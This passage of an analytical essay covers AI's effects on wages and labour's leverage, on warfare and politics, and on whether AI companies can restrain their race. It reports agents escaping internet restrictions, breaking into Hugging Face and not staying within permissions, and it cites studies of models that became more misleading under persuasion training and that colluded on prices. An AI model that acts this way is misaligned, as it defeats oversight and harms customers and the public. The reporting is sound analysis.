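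|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 29% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 5% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

At an elasticity of 2, the wage rises more than fivefold even as labour's share collapses. Workers become much richer but lose most of their leverage. A strike by half of them would cut output by 27 per cent with one machine, but by only 5 per cent with a hundred. At an elasticity of 0.5, the loss from the same strike rises from 33 to 50 per cent. A government or employer deciding whom to listen to would care more about the output lost to a strike (last column) than about the wage.

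Historical evidence favours the low elasticities. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the bottleneck. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, but it would probably have sped up if machines could multiply without workers.

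But these estimates come from economies that used looms, lorries and office computers. AI could add more machines without changing σ, in which case history is a good guide, or it could raise σ.

Workers can also lose out while σ between tasks stays low. In an economy that needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, nine of which machines do for almost nothing, nearly all the income goes to the people who do the tenth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is why a live string quartet costs more in a world of cheap recordings. If machines can do the tenth task a year later, that income goes to the machines' owners. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models two opposing effects. Improving machines at the tasks they already do favours workers, while automating new tasks favours capital. If automation spreads fast enough, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent even though the tasks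 are complements.

### If machines could do every task

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes that tasks differ in how complex they are to automate. Automation can keep raising wages if there are always enough harder tasks left for people. But if complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse before they do. The paper bases its timelines on computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow at first but collapse before full automation. In the five-year scenario, the collapse begins in the third year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

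The simulations are better evidence about the order of events than about their timing. The order matters because both camps should expect good wages and plenty of jobs in the early years, so neither can cite them as proof.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens after the transition to AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He divides work into *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which need not. Bottleneck work might include food and energy production, and supplementary work might include live performance and hospitality. If computing power grows without limit, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

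Restrepo explains why people could be replaced even if they specialised in whatever they do comparatively best, as small countries do when they trade with large ones. Suppose machines did all the engineering and people did all the nursing, and nursing was a bottleneck. Engineering could grow a thousandfold while the number of nurses stayed the same. Nursing would then become so expensive that it would be worth using computing power to do it, however much that took.

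Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power is scarce and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But they stop following economic growth. If the computing power needed to replace a bookkeeper for a year could produce $30,000 of output elsewhere, no employer has reason to pay her more than that, even after the economy has grown tenfold. In the limit, labour's share is at most

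human computing equivalent / (machine computing + human computing equivalent)

and it tends to zero as machine computing grows. Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a while. He puts the world's existing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a person's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion people then amount to at least 8 × 10²⁴, about eight thousand times the machines. Matching even that low estimate would take 13 doublings of the stock of computers, and matching the high one would take 23. These numbers are crude, since nobody knows how much computing power it takes to replace a person's work.

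Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for scarce resources such as land and energy. He thinks this danger is limited, because AGI would help expand their supply.

In a published reply, Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) find it much less certain that workers will gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use many machines and could lose from further automation. Wages tend to fall for workers whose most expert tasks are automated. Restrepo's own model also allows for sharp losses. In it, wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power is holding automation back, but they can drop abruptly if firms already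 have plenty of computers when better software arrives.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that the end state is near. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades in work that machines could already do. They also point to ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI system scored 16 per cent in 2025, against 62 per cent for the average person. Progress since then has weakened their argument about ability more than their argument about cost. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the series, the best score was below 1 per cent in March 2026, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in the ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like comparison.

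They also object that some work is valued because a human does it. People watch athletes because athletes struggle, and a robot that ran faster would not replace them. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23 per cent of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. Such demand could support many livelihoods, but it would not make people useful to a state at war or to a firm whose customers are other firms.

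### Rich countries without many people

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and know-how for workers who lacked them. Trammell and Patel conclude that under full automation, an underused workforce would no longer be an asset. Countries' relative incomes per person would then roughly reflect how much capital each had at the start, and the country that attracted the most investment might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Population, which has been a route to power since the first farmers outnumbered the foragers, would stop being one.

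In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent, but disputes that labour's share will fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must accumulate for ever. Capital will keep accumulating only if returns stay high enough to reward savers however many machines there are. A shortage of land could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because it makes equipment obsolete. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and its owner wants a 5 per cent return. If the robot lasts ten years, it has to earn about $15,000 a year, but if a better model makes it worthless in two, it has to earn $55,000 a year.

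Albrecht's objection is a good one to the forecast that labour's share will fall to zero, but workers can lose leverage without that happening. In the formula with σ = 2, labour's share is 30 per cent when there are about 5.4 machines per worker, and a strike by half the workforce costs 17 per cent of output, down from 27. Employers would still miss those workers, but at a share of 9 per cent they would hardly notice the strike. The difference between Albrecht's intermediate world and the extreme one therefore matters a lot to the first position. An outcome between the two would weaken people's bargaining power without removing it.

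Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a darker possibility in which people lose ownership of advanced AI systems and have to compete with them for resources. They compare it to the world of Thomas Malthus, who thought that population would always grow until food ran short. Human biology turns food and housing into new people about as slowly as it always has, while the cost of making another AI system keeps falling. At first people would gain from cheap goods, since AI would mostly use materials that people care little about, such as silicon. As the systems multiplied, they would outbid people for land and energy, as in the severe outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if many couples decided that they could not afford children.

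Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people by barring them from selling their land and energy rights to AI systems, which might be more patient and able to pay more. Cheap copying causes scarcity in their scenario, as it does in Hanson's economy of emulated minds, but their version depends on AI systems acting for themselves. If people own the systems, the same abundance makes the owners rich and leads to the disputes about ownership that divide Davidson and Kulveit.

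Some people who build and sell AI, and know it well, also expect labour to lose its value. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who thinks comparative advantage will keep people relevant in the short term but that AI will eventually become too effective and cheap for this to last. It also quotes Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who wrote that the price of labour "will fall toward zero".

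### What the systems could do by autumn 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives this "time horizon" as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer than that.

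The January table implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. At either rate, the horizon would grow from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a working week within about two years.

A system with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to do two days of someone's job. It fails half the time on tasks of that length, and few employers could tolerate that without a person checking the results. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also self-contained and have a clear measure of success, whereas office workers spend much of their time finding out what a client wants or remembering why a colleague rejected the same idea last year.

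In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has reproduced the figure, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentage. If the figure is roughly right, AI is taking over both the direction and the execution of AI research, which could speed up automation in every other field. But AI research is unusually easy to automate, because its practitioners work in code, test their ideas on computers and know the tools better than anyone.

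### What firms have done with them

Adoption across the economy looks slower. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the answers by employment and estimated that 11 per cent of Americans were using AI at work in late 2025, slightly fewer than before. That question covered only AI used to produce goods and services. A broader question gives higher figures. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) shows the share of firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Surveys of other samples find far more use, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from who answers and how much from what counts as use.

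AI use has rarely led to fewer jobs so far. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but over 90 per cent said it had not affected employment between 2023 and 2025, and 89 per cent saw no effect on productivity. The executives expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7 per cent by 2028, while American employees who answered the same question expected a rise of 0.5 per cent.

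More recent figures for small firms are similar. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August survey of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of those using AI, 84 per cent had not changed their workforce because of it, 6 per cent had cut staff and 5 per cent had added some. These owners are not typical of American business. PYMNTS found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off, so a count of layoffs would miss much of the effect. Drago and Laine expect pyramid replacement to begin with skipped hires.

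Software is the best place to look for a gap between work and results, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A release also needs design, testing and a decision about what is worth making. If coding and all this other work had equal weights in the formula above, and the other work stayed constant, the two figures would imply an elasticity of about 0.3, which would make people strong complements to AI in making software. The true elasticity may be higher, because the calculation uses the largest rise in coding and some of that code may lead to releases later. The figures also come from a time when AI did little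 of the other work, and *Data-Driven Automation* explains how quickly people could lose their advantage in it.

### The missing beginners

The most discussed evidence of replacement concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records covering millions of Americans. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations did better. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap at 19 per cent but does not find that AI has displaced workers in general.

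Other changes in 2022 could have hurt young programmers even without AI. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. A change in US tax law that year also made software development more expensive. Firms that want to shrink often start by hiring fewer graduates.

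Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly answer this by comparing workers within the same firm. If higher interest rates hurt a company, they should hurt its young receptionists and young programmers equally. The decline still appears in this comparison, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. But a company can respond to higher rates by cutting some projects and not others, so the comparison does not rule out interest rates as a cause.

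Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, 2025) found that the mix of American occupations had been changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of computing, and that the change began before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found average effects on pay and hours close to zero. Both results are consistent with job losses confined to beginners in a few American occupations. If employment for those beginners kept falling behind after interest rates fell and hiring recovered elsewhere, it would be harder to blame the economy.

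So far, the figures on ability favour the first position and the figures on employment favour the sceptics. Korinek and Suh's scenarios would also produce this pattern at an early stage. The employment evidence counts against claims that AI has already replaced people and forecasts that it would do so within months of each new model, but it is little help in predicting employment in 2035.

### Workers, soldiers and supporters

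Most of this research concerns people as workers. States have also needed people to fight and to support, or at least tolerate, their governments. AI could affect each of these roles at a different speed.

Ukraine has been the main test of machines in battle. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Most of those drones had human pilots, and other people built, repaired and carried them. Ukraine still ran short of infantry, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum age of conscription from 27 to 25. Drones replaced many shells and some of the people who fired them, but neither army could hold ground without soldiers. Some drones can already steer themselves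 on the final approach to a target if the enemy jams their signal. If drones could fly whole missions themselves, a state would need fewer pilots, though it might still need soldiers in trenches.

People matter politically because they vote, because they can rebel, and because officials and police can refuse orders. Some evidence suggests that AI already weakens people's ability to rebel. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that protests then became less likely. Police officers still have to make the arrests, but the technology makes each officer more effective, so a government needs the loyalty of fewer of them.

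AI may also make it easier for leaders to win support. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that developers could make the models considerably more persuasive, though this often made them less accurate. A politician who can persuade voters this way still needs their votes but has less need to earn them by governing well.

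Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power after their labour loses its value. They argue that power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy, and that AI may spread the power to destroy more widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They hope societies can find a safer way to keep power widely shared, much as people go to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit. The history of voting rights gives some support to the idea that a capacity for destruction brings political power, since European elites often extended the vote out of fear. But a ruler who fears that any citizen might release a virus has a strong reason to watch all of them, and AI would also make this surveillance easier.

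### Signs that people had stopped mattering

Labour's share of income is the obvious measure of whether AI is replacing people, but it changes for many reasons. In the third quarter of 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54 per cent for businesses outside farming, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Much of the decline came before modern AI. A further fall would be stronger evidence that AI was replacing people if it were largest in the industries that used AI most, and if those industries were also growing fastest.

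Strikes and sudden departures test more directly whether people are still needed, because they show how much an employer loses without them. If a firm lost half its skilled staff and its output hardly dipped for a year, it would resemble the economy with an elasticity of 2 and a hundred machines. One firm might have been overstaffed, but the same result across many industries, including hospitals and power companies, would suggest that people were no longer the bottleneck. Wages would offer a second clue. In Restrepo's model, the wage for a skill eventually depends on the cost of replicating it with computing power, so wages would stop rising with the economy and follow the price of computing instead.

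We could also look at how much human work goes into making machines. Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One way is to add up the human hours behind each new data center, from the copper mine to the final wiring, and compare them with what the data center produces. As long as electricians and miners still have to put in many hours, a country needs people to have machines. If the total fell towards zero, a rival could expand without people.

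If badly educated countries overtook better-educated ones, that would count against the sceptics. Trammell and Patel's forecast would also look right if those countries did so by accumulating computers rather than by selling oil. The Gulf states are already attracting data centres for their energy rather than their workers. The forecast would look wrong if poor countries kept catching up by training workers to use AI.

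A sign that AI could replace soldiers would be an army that took and held territory with a small fraction as many troops as an opponent with similar technology. Governments have survived strikes before, but they still needed people to guard the power stations. A sign that they no longer needed such support would be a government that survived a general strike, even as many of its police refused orders, because machines kept the power on and crowds off the streets.

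## Can rivals hold back?

A state that could manage without its people could still choose how to treat them, unless competition with its rivals took away that choice. Each of the four positions assumes something about how much choice competitors have. Value erosion requires strong and lasting pressure, for example, while Davidson expects a few leaders to be able to coordinate. The AI companies are a good test of whether rivals can hold back, because they compete hard, say publicly that their product is dangerous, and have had several reasons to slow down.

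### Racing without being in a race

People can build AI very fast without being in a contest that rewards speed. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where only checkers wins prizes. They are playing chess, but that is the wrong strategy for anyone who wants a prize. She then imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

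Companies cite the race to justify putting other people at risk and to explain why they don't try to persuade rivals to slow down. Grace points out that both arguments fail unless moving fast is in a company's interest.

Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a prize of 100. If one rushes and the other is careful, the one that rushes wins 80 per cent of the time. But a rushed system has a probability *d* of turning on its owner, in which case the winner gets nothing. The first company can then expect:

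| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 50 | 20 |
| First company rushes | 80(1 − d) | 50(1 − d) |

If *d* is below 37.5 per cent, a company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. The companies therefore race, although both would do better if both were careful. If *d* is above 60 per cent, rushing is a mistake even against a rival that rushes. Between those figures, a company should rush only if it expects its rival to, so both could hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. These thresholds would be lower if a disloyal system did more damage than losing the contest.

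The companies act on their estimates of *d*, and Dafoe gives a reason to expect those estimates to be wrong. When evidence about safety is hard to interpret, each competitor may believe its own work is safer than everyone else's. If the true risk were 65 per cent and each company put its own at 30 per cent, both would race even though neither should want to win. He also mentions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimates the prize. Similarly, the fastest AI company may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

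### Why the bomb was easier to restrain

States have held back from using dangerous technology before. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Dafoe attributes partly to a taboo. But he and the historian Waqar Zaidi give six reasons why military AI would probably be harder to control.

Dangerous uses are harder to separate from beneficial ones in AI than in nuclear technology, and AI's beneficial uses are worth far more. More countries have the equipment and expertise to develop AI, and its dangers are harder to understand than those of a bomb. Inspectors would also struggle to verify an agreement on AI, because a dangerous cyber-weapon is much harder to detect than a nuclear test or a missile.

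The sixth reason is that the strategic gradient, Dafoe's term for how much advantage each further advance brings, may stay steep for AI. Once a country has enough thermonuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, the 300th warhead adds little. But a state with very good AI systems may still gain a lot from slightly better ones. In the contest model, rivals would then always have a reason to spend more.

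Dafoe supports this with the example of China, which kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. That restraint ended soon afterwards, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600. The United States had more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, far more than it needed to retaliate. When getting further ahead brings little advantage, rivals lose less by holding back, but governments may keep racing anyway.

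Nobody knows how steep the gradient for AI will be. The best reason to expect a steep one is that AI increasingly helps build its successors, so a small lead could grow by itself. The gradient would matter less if rivals could copy each advance within months, because no lead would last long enough to be decisive.

Dafoe considers several ways out of a race. The side in the lead can simply stop, which may embolden the other side but usually still reduces total risk. Agreements are more ambitious because the rivals have to decide what is too dangerous, check that nobody is doing it and punish anyone who does. Checking is difficult because of the secrecy problem that Davidson raised. Dafoe suggests that impartial outside bodies could help, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material.

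### Training a model to win customers

Researchers can also make AI systems compete and observe the results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of the text, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them.

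The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each version. Finally, they tested the trained models on new material and used a stronger model to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Trained model's win rate against the untrained one | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after |
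|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Populist campaign language and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also became more common. All this happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

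Competition did not always make a model less honest, however. Llama's social media posts won more often after training and contained fewer false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, which suggests that the training itself may make a model less honest, whether or not dishonesty helps it win. The study compares trained models with untrained ones, so it can't fully separate the effects of competition from those of further training.

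The table also allows a rough estimate of how much advantage a company would lose by insisting on honesty. After training, 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches were misleading. Even if every one of them won and would have lost without its false claim, removing them would take only 2.6 points off a win rate that had risen by 5.9 points. The company would still have kept more than half of its advantage, so most of what made the pitches persuasive was apparently something other than lies the checking model could detect. For Qwen's social media posts, the same worst case would take away 4.8 of the 7.5 points gained.

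El and Zou also asked real people to compare pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training worked on people, but it doesn't show that they were responding to the false claims.

### Two sellers who avoid a price war

In another experiment, AI competitors competed less hard than they could have. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language models set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each model saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next round. The researchers told the models to maximise long-run profit but did not suggest cooperating. The models could communicate only through their prices.

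Suppose the product in the experiment costs 1 to make. Under the experiment's demand formula, if each firm chose its best price for a single round, both would charge about 1.47 and each would earn about 22. If one owner controlled both firms, both would charge about 1.92 and each would earn about 34. If separate firms were charging that higher price and one cut its price to 1.66, it would earn about 41 in that round, a gain of about 7. But if its rival responded with a lasting price war, the firm would earn about 11 less in every later round than if both had kept the higher price.

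In 42 runs with GPT-4, the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. The firms earned close to monopoly profits when the instructions repeated that profit came first. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged more. The models also tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases over several rounds. The researchers report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

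These models held back without any agreement or goodwill, because each could observe its rival's actions and respond to them. Customers paid more as a result. So restraint between rivals can harm everyone else, and greater capability does not necessarily make competition between AI systems fiercer.

Neither experiment can show how much pressure competition will put on companies or states. El and Zou's simulated customers never returned a product or warned their friends, and no regulator fined the seller. Fish and colleagues' firms could not go bankrupt, and no new firm entered the market to undercut them. No competitor in either experiment had to decide whether to risk a disaster to stay ahead. The pricing agents also knew each other's exact prices, whereas an AI company may not know for months what its rivals are training.

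### Broken pledges and real pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is probably about as direct as a company's evidence of competitive pressure will get, since Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution and now made that caution depend on its rivals.

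There is also evidence that AI companies can hold back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Drivers obey the flag partly because officials can punish them, but Siegler noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to hold back.

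Anthropic's chief executive then called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. But he opposed stopping altogether because he thought it would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

His most concrete proposal was for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside an AI company. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have employee-like access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario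 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

Independent evaluators could make a company's promises more credible to its rivals, because they would notice if the company broke them. Dafoe suggests similar outside bodies for states. Evaluators would not help with a company that refused to let them in.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves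 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. It also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The models in the pricing experiment did not face this uncertainty.

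These pauses are good evidence that competition does not force companies to ignore every danger, but weaker evidence that a company would give up an advantage to protect other people. A company whose agents attack other businesses and escape their restrictions has selfish reasons to stop and fix them. In the worked example, an incident raises the company's own estimate of *d*, perhaps far enough to make rushing a mistake.

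### Those who did not want to slow down

Other leaders were less willing. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example supports voluntary caution, but under that approach each company decides when caution is necessary. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

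Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). But on 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It might spread good habits, but a company could abandon them if it came to find them burdensome.

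The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, as the Washington-Moscow hotline could after 1963. As announced, the channel does not limit what either country may build.

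Amodei's position shows how difficult a limit would be. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips and data centres. A longer American lead would let the United States slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but it would also deepen the Chinese fears that Ferguson described.

### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It had planned to begin in November, so the delay was at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If so, the delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

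The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January with its progress on security. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

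Six weeks is short even at the current pace. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. A company that waited that long would keep more than three-quarters of a six-month lead, but would fall behind a rival it had been level with. Waiting therefore does the least harm to a leader, and under Anthropic's February policy only a leader would still be expected to pause. A leader's delay is weak evidence of what the same company would do if it were losing.

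The delay may even have saved money. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 per cent of it on serving paying users. The other $6.5 billion or so went on training, research and serving free users, among other things. Borrowing had also become more expensive for many AI companies, which gave them another reason to spend less on the next model.

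Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. On the day it announced the delay, its share price rose by 16 per cent. A broker recommended the shares and they joined an important index that same day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise, but investors did not punish the company for slowing down.

This makes the delay a smaller sacrifice but more interesting evidence about the race. If a company can train its models more slowly, spend less and keep its investors happy, competition may reward speed less than the companies have claimed. It would take much longer than six weeks to be sure, because customers and investors may leave once a rival releases something better. Other companies were already active in other areas, with Amazon introducing an open-weight model of its own and Meta beginning to sell a portable AI assistant before OpenAI had a comparable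 product.

### Asking for a law

Both companies said they could not continue like this alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. He wants a law because a single company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger everyone. Under his proposals, regulators could block the training or release of a model if its safeguards were too weak for its abilities.

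A few hours later, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They want shared standards so that more careful companies are not put at a disadvantage, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. But they do not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They propose to measure a model's progress by how well it predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that laboratories calculate this differently.

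Competition law makes it harder for rival companies to agree privately to slow down together, because a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei wants governments to allow limited exceptions for cooperation on safety. The pricing agents coordinated without communicating, but they had public prices to guide them.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors, as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, alleged in 2025. In October 2026 a draft bill it was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the part about whether federal rules would override state ones. A company can sincerely want a safety law and also profit from it, so its motives matter less than whether the rules would apply to Anthropic as strictly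 as to everyone else.

Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies often become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its example encourages others to race as well as to adopt safety practices. He thinks a company could set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic has less need to lead than its strategy implies.

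### Weeks compared with years

Earlier rivals held back for much longer. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. They largely complied, but built more cruisers instead, much as an AI company can continue smaller experiments while it delays a large one. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each navy could be fairly sure that the others were keeping to the treaty.

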